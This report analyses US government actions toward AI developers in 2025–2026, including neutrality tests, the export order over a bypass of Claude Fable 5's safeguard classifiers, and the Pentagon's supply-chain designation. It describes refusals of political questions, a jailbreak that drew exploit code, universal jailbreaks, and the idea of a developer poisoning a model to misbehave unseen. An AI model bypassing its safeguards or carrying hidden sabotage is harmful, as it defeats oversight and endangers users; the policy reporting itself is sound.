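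Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the answers. It ran the Claude models with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that these prompts can noticeably affect the results. In its favour, it published the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and two competitors scored higher than Claude.

Later Claude models have scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that April. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose mostly because Mythos 5.1 treated requests for humorous political stories and for persuasive arguments more fairly. If the score is the share of pairs that passed, Mythos 5.1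 still treated about 23 pairs unevenly.

Anthropic also explains that the more aspects of an answer a test compares, the fewer models will count as even-handed. For example, models would rarely pass if both answers in a pair had to include a qualifying word such as "although" within the first ten words, because wording varies even between balanced answers.

### Opposite verdicts on a refusal

If a user asks a chatbot to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and it declines, its response is neutral by one reasonable definition, because it favours no president or party. Fisher and colleagues list refusal among their ways to approximate neutrality, and rate it as fair and safe but not very useful.

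Another reasonable definition counts the refusal itself as bias. OpenAI's test penalises a model that declines a political question without a valid reason, because people are entitled to help with political questions, as with any others. The refusal that passed under the first definition would fail this test unless the grader accepted the chatbot's reason.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes, and treats the refusals as a sign that their guardrails against politicization were hard to get around. An agency that used OpenAI's definition could mark both models down for the same refusals.

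### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

Missouri officials had already objected to chatbots' answers to this question. On July 9, 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, the office of the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A conservative group, MRC Free Speech America, had asked six chatbots for the ranking. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of them, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last and that one had refused to answer. The letter cited Trump's Jewish family members and his support for Israel as evidence that the ranking was wrong.

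Such a ranking has no factually correct answer because it depends on how one weighs policies, speeches and allies. The letter nevertheless treated the chatbots' answers as possible consumer deception under state law. It requested all documents on the design or use of the AI to suppress any "input" in order to produce a curated answer, which could cover much of a company's record of how it trains a model. It also suggested that biased answers might cost a company its legal immunity as a neutral publisher, much as India's government has done with its own platforms. The companies' replies to the letter were to be voluntary.

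xAI, the maker of Grok, got no letter. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, a critical column whose author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, notes that Grok had just been calling itself "MechaHitler" and advocating violence. If antisemitism was the concern, Grok was an obvious place to start.

A more innocent explanation is that Bailey's office wrote to every company whose chatbot had given an answer it disliked. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) lists the six chatbots as Gemini, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Copilot, Grok and DeepSeek. The explanation holds if the four companies that got letters made the three chatbots that ranked Trump last and the one that refused. It would also account for why DeepSeek, which has no obvious political allies in Missouri, got no letter. But in that case a company could satisfy the office only by changing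 what its chatbot said about the president, since even a refusal had counted against one of the six.

Two legal scholars told Platformer that the companies would have a strong legal case if they resisted. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats of legal action to make private companies punish or suppress speech on the government's behalf. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that the same principle applies to threats of a consumer protection case. Evelyn Douek, who studies content moderation, called the fraud theory ridiculous but warned that the law matters little if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. Three of the four companies, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, declined to comment or did not respond to Platformer's questions.

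### Grok and the federal government

That same month, xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic won contracts with the same ceiling, so the award doesn't show that the government favoured Grok. The award also came before the order, and the later guidance exempts national security systems.

In August 2025 Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to bar Grok under the order. Their argument was reasonable, since Grok had praised Hitler, which is neither truthful nor neutral. But the rules gave xAI several possible answers. It could say that the praise was an unintended fault, whereas the order forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding ideology. It could add that it publishes Grok's system prompt, which is one of the disclosures the order accepts. A few months later it could also have cited Grok 4's 96% on Anthropic's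 test, though that test uses single requests about ordinary American political disputes and wasn't designed to catch this sort of failure.

The budget office's memo that December didn't mention Grok or any other product. Public Citizen won its case over cosmetic dyes because the Delaney Clause left the FDA no choice. The group has no such claim here, because the order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The administration can therefore decline to apply the principles to a company without having to defend that choice under the order to the company's critics.

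Neither the memo nor the Energy Department's letter names a contract that an agency has ended or refused under the principles, and it is unclear whether there is one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose over limits on military use, not political slant. Refusals would be harder to spot than terminations. The memo lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if they list this among the criteria in advance. A company could then lose the sale because its neutrality documents impressed an official less than a rival's, without anyone accusing it of a violation or giving it time to fix one.

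## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government went beyond setting terms for its own purchases and restricted a company's sales to other customers. The Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that evening, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. Whether Anthropic could comply depended on what the government was demanding. No developer could provide a model that nobody can jailbreak, but Anthropic could and did repair the one fault.

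### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, such as finding weaknesses in their own software.

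Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, tested Fable and told Anthropic about a bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but added that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

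The order came a day later, on June 12. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

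On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

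### How a bar on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters usually concern specific buyers.

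The order covered nearly everybody, because Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter applied "until further notice" and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

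US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Seattle as well as one in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since an IP address may show roughly where they are but not their citizenship. It could obey the order that evening only by cutting off everyone, including Americans.

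The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using it against all foreigners worldwide.

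It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Since 2009, the department had issued three advisory opinions in which remote use of cloud software did not count. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a rival could train its own model on enough of Fable's answers to extract some of its abilities. The essay doubts that this possibility makes using Fable an export, because under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

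### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, who still advised the White House on AI, gave the administration's side on X, in an account that Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak serious enough to allow the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused.

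Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, described a narrow finding. The company said it had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

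The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, whereas Anthropic's source described a single afternoon. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first dismissed the bypass as "not a real issue", while a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to work on the fault but not to take Fable down in the meantime.

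Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) also links the order to officials' suspicions that a group connected to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards could not have settled that worry. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. They also report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

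A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Whoever was right, the dispute would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak, and why the first step toward restoring access, on June 26, was a list of approved users.

### Comparison tests and a new filter

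Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much cheaper model. If these results are right, the bypass in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from other models. The tests are weaker evidence about what the bypass might have made possible against a harder target. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it wanted its product back on sale.

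Fable's main protection against hackers is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Many security tasks are equally useful to attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

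Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets through the safety margin but reaches nothing dangerous. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour. A universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The company classed Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by June 30.

By that classification, hardly anything had gone wrong, but Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging than the old one did. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant both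 sets, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate. But the public heard about this judgment from Anthropic.

Blocking exactly 99% of attempts would still give someone who tried 100 times about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

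### Perfection or one repair

Some evidence suggests that officials wanted a standard that no developer could meet. Herrera and Nolan refer to press accounts in which the government insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. An administration official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Every developer knows that its models could be jailbroken, so by that reasoning every release is at fault. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

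If the standard was perfect resistance, nobody could have met it in June 2026. AI Village, a group that has run public contests to break AI systems, calls weak guardrails a fundamental limitation of language models in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*. It argues that a demand for perfect resistance "would be impossible to apply consistently across frontier models". AI Village was not neutral, since it had helped draft an open letter against the order, but testers with no stake in the dispute had reached similar conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Franco (2026), who runs an AI security laboratory in Italy, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

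Safeguards do differ in strength, though. AISI found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. A government could reasonably demand the stronger safeguards, even though neither set is perfect.

Other evidence suggests that the government wanted only one jailbreak fixed. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Anthropic announced that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, and the government still accepted a filter that doesn't catch everything, which it could not have done if it had insisted on perfection.

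Beyond the filter, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this work was already under way. Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentions a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, so the promises seem to have mattered. They concern security, so they are more relevant to the violation than, say, a change in a chatbot's answers about the president. But an official can value cooperation for its own sake. One source told Axios that, without perfect safeguards, the answer might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

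In the end, then, the government probably required one repair and closer cooperation. It is harder to establish what it required on June 12 because its letter set no standard. On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for one (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria would end the restriction, who would decide, and whether the department had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

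S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The bureau had not done that evaluation itself, and Kessler said CAISI does such work. The order also had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications normally get. Kessler said that review was not required.

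A government can quickly issue a confidential letter that states no standard, which matters if a dangerous model is already in public use. The letter also left the government free to insist on perfect safeguards or accept much weaker ones, and Anthropic could not know which until the talks ended.

### Did capability explain the choice?

The government had a respectable reason to start with Anthropic. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind a guard, so a complete bypass of the guard would have given the public a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Days before the order, Amodei had also argued that governments should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, though with protection against favouritism.

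The reason is weaker if the concern was a particular level of hacking ability. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos, and GPT-5.5 was available to anyone. That comparison was with the April version of Mythos, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos 5. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's safety report, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about.

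| Model | Bypasses that testers reported | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Universal jailbreak | No known restriction |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Amazon's bypass, which Anthropic called minor | Licence requirement for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch | Limited launch at the government's request, for about 12 days |

The strength of the safeguards therefore doesn't explain the choice. Independent tests the following month support this conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports the results of running the same automated attacks against four models. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a technique that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every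 field and $24 for hacking alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 it tested, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

These tests came after Anthropic had added its new filter, so they don't measure Fable's safeguards as they were on June 12. They also used a low-effort attacker, which may be why FAR.AI's software couldn't break GPT-5.6's safeguards when AISI's experts had. The price of a bypass alone doesn't measure danger either, because a cheap bypass of a model that is mediocre at hacking may matter less than an expensive bypass of one that is brilliant at it. Still, an official looking for the weakest safeguards would not have started with Fable.

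Jassy's warning had covered every company's models. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The earlier Pentagon dispute made people suspicious, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. A White House official told Axios that the order and the dispute were unrelated. The quarrel over access to Mythos is another possible explanation, because officials had lost trust in how Anthropic chose its users. That is a legitimate concern for a security agency, but the department could have stated it in the letter.

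### OpenAI's limited launch

The treatment of GPT-5.6 is evidence that the government was not interested only in punishing Anthropic. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

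OpenAI rated its new models as high risk in cybersecurity but below the top level of its scale. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this work with officials began before Anthropic's models went offline, and that Lutnick and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release two days before the launch. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". On July 8 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

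Both companies got permission after fixing the specific bypasses that testers had reported, and neither had to prove that no others existed. The main difference was that OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after launch, which took away a tool that customers had already begun to use. OpenAI lost perhaps two weeks of sales to the general public. Early consultation doesn't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release.

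OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but the threat behind it made refusing hard. Anthropic's models were already offline when the request came. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a reason not to rely on a single supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

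### A framework that few people can read

The voluntary process comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. He had dropped an earlier version at the last minute, when technology leaders had already gathered for the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. The final order told agencies to do two things within 60 days:

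1. create a classified test to determine which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models"
2. agree a voluntary framework with developers, under which the government could have up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model and help choose "trusted partners" to use it early

The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration created one anyway by forcing one company to withdraw its models and deciding when another could launch. The centre, a left-leaning critic of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It mainly objects to letting a president decide alone and in secret. It imagines an administration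 that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other.

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The text isn't classified, but the official said that was no reason to "broadcast" it. A group of technology companies had already seen it. A start-up outside that group can't tell whether its next model falls under the framework, what the government will test or how to qualify as a trusted partner. This secrecy falls short of Fuller's requirement that laws be public.

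Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Published thresholds might show a developer how to stay just below them, and a list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking tool would help thieves. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) doesn't ask for the classified thresholds. The nonprofit had used freedom of information law to request the framework's text, its legal basis, the participants, and the criteria for granting access. It got no documents from the four agencies it asked, and sued them in federal court in Washington on September 1.

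The complaint argues that the request is urgent because companies release new models every few weeks or months, so the government may make several rounds of decisions before an ordinary lawsuit ends. It also points out that OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on the July attack on Hugging Face within about six weeks, while nobody outside the process knows whether the framework tests for such behaviour. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the text, according to Semafor. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent voices.)

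### Scoring a jailbreak

If perfect resistance is impossible, companies and governments need some way to tell a trivial bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic proposed a scale on June 30, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
2. Breadth: for how many kinds of attack does it work?
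3. Ease of weaponization: how much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

In early July Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The four scores combine into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

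Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would presumably rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything Fable did. But the same draft lists writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The bypass was therefore a failure of the safeguards, though a harmless one if the tests were right. An official could call it a violation because the safeguards failed, or use the scale and see little reason to act.

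A jailbreak's score also depends on what other companies do. The draft gives the example of a user who tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it scores zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of extra harm. But it also means that a careless company can lower everyone's scores by releasing a powerful model with weak safeguards, because whatever attackers can get from that model no longer counts as a gain when they get it from another one.

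A scale would limit an enforcer only if the government adopted it and attached consequences to each level. If a rule had let officials suspend a model only for a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above, Anthropic could have asked the department on June 12 to show its score, and a court could have checked the calculation. The right to raise a score at discretion would weaken this protection, since an official who wanted to act could raise a CJS-1 to a CJS-3. The companies drafting the scale would also benefit from low scores if they did the scoring, though Amazon's report shows that a partner can provide unwelcome evidence.

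FAR.AI suggests a different sort of threshold. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists known attacks that a frontier model should withstand, and includes only those that some developers already defend against. The standard doesn't certify that a model is safe, but a company can test its model against the list before release. If the model fails, the company can't claim that passing was impossible, because competitors have done it.

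Either approach relies on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. After the shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. It pays nothing, but researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. Other companies may not want to invite reports if a single one can lead to a product being taken off the market.

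## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The department argued that a company able to alter its AI models might make them fail during a war. Every AI developer can alter its models, but Anthropic stood out because it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the department could respond to that refusal with this designation.

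### Two uses that Anthropic wouldn't allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon eventually allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) finds that the Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

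That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. The department's objection to that was fair, since a commander in a crisis can't wait for a supplier to answer a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned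 Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

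Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the contractor ban.

### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals ruling on the newer law, sets out its requirements, and Lin's ruling does the same for the older one:

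| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| What the government can forbid | Supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts to perform work for it |
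| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main procedural check | Risk assessment and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which can come afterwards in an urgent case |
| Result in court | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Neither law stops a contractor from using Claude in its unrelated commercial work. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, the Justice Department said in court that the Section 3252 designation would even let a contractor use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. That exception is odd if the fear was that Claude might secretly sabotage such systems.

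Lawfare counted one earlier reported use of these powers by the government under either law, from September 2025, so there is almost no past practice to compare with Anthropic's treatment.

The department also took shortcuts. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before it uses Section 3252, but Michael wrote the assessment while still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth used the 2018 Act's exception for urgent cases to act before hearing from the company. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeals court brief that it received the determination, dated March 3, on March 19.

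### What a supplier can do after delivery

Michael warned in his four-page assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed its "redlines".

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can change it or cut off access at any time. Anthropic can't do this with Claude Gov, the military's version. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was only a contractual promise, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

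By the summer the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It now argued that the company might "poison" a future model by training it to misbehave in ways the department wouldn't notice. Lin replied that the department tests each model on the kinds of task it is meant for and decides when to install it. Anthropic won the point because the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The tests might still miss a well-hidden fault, because nobody can yet fully predict a large model's behaviour by inspecting it.

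That uncertainty applies to every developer. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. When the appeals court heard arguments in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model. If the danger is a developer's control over a model after delivery, a company that hosts its own model poses a greater risk than Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

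The government's better argument combines ability with motive. Any developer could tamper with its next model, but Anthropic had announced that it objected to some military uses and had asked questions about a real operation. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A customer might reasonably worry more about a vendor that disapproves of its work than about an equally capable one that doesn't. Lawfare thought the designations had serious legal problems but agreed that Claude gave some cause for concern about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor.

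This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but weaker evidence of future sabotage. A company planning to deceive the department would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic stated its objections openly and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The motive argument also leaves it unclear how Anthropic could have fixed the problem. Hegseth had told the company it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause. But the government later said in a court filing that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have been enough.

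### What competitors accepted

In a memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him asking in the same memo for models "free from usage policy constraints". The department had therefore made the demand general policy before the ultimatum, which is evidence against the idea that it invented the clause to trap Anthropic. The demand was also possible to meet, since a company could do so by signing.

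OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after the department broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's announcement, the agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The weapons restriction applied where law or department policy already required human control. OpenAI would supply its models through the cloud and keep control of its safety software.

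On paper, both companies objected to much the same uses. They differed mainly on who would decide what was allowed. Anthropic's limits would have applied even to uses the law permitted, whereas OpenAI's limit on weapons depended on rules that the government can change. A military buyer could reasonably prefer OpenAI's terms. Amodei did not think they offered real protection, and he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained.

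OpenAI says it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, but the department signed with OpenAI. This counts against the theory that a supplier's control is itself the risk. The companies' willingness to accept the clause explains their different treatment much better than their ability to interfere does.

### Two courts on the same events

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair procedure and that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns covert acts by an adversary, not open disagreements over contract terms. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

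Some of the evidence came from the department itself. In his assessment, Michael listed Anthropic's contract terms among the reasons for concern, but he also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin saw no sign in this that the department genuinely feared the company was a saboteur.

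The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act on September 25, by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Act doesn't require a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that sided with Anthropic, describes how the majority used ordinary definitions of the statute's words. To "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it.

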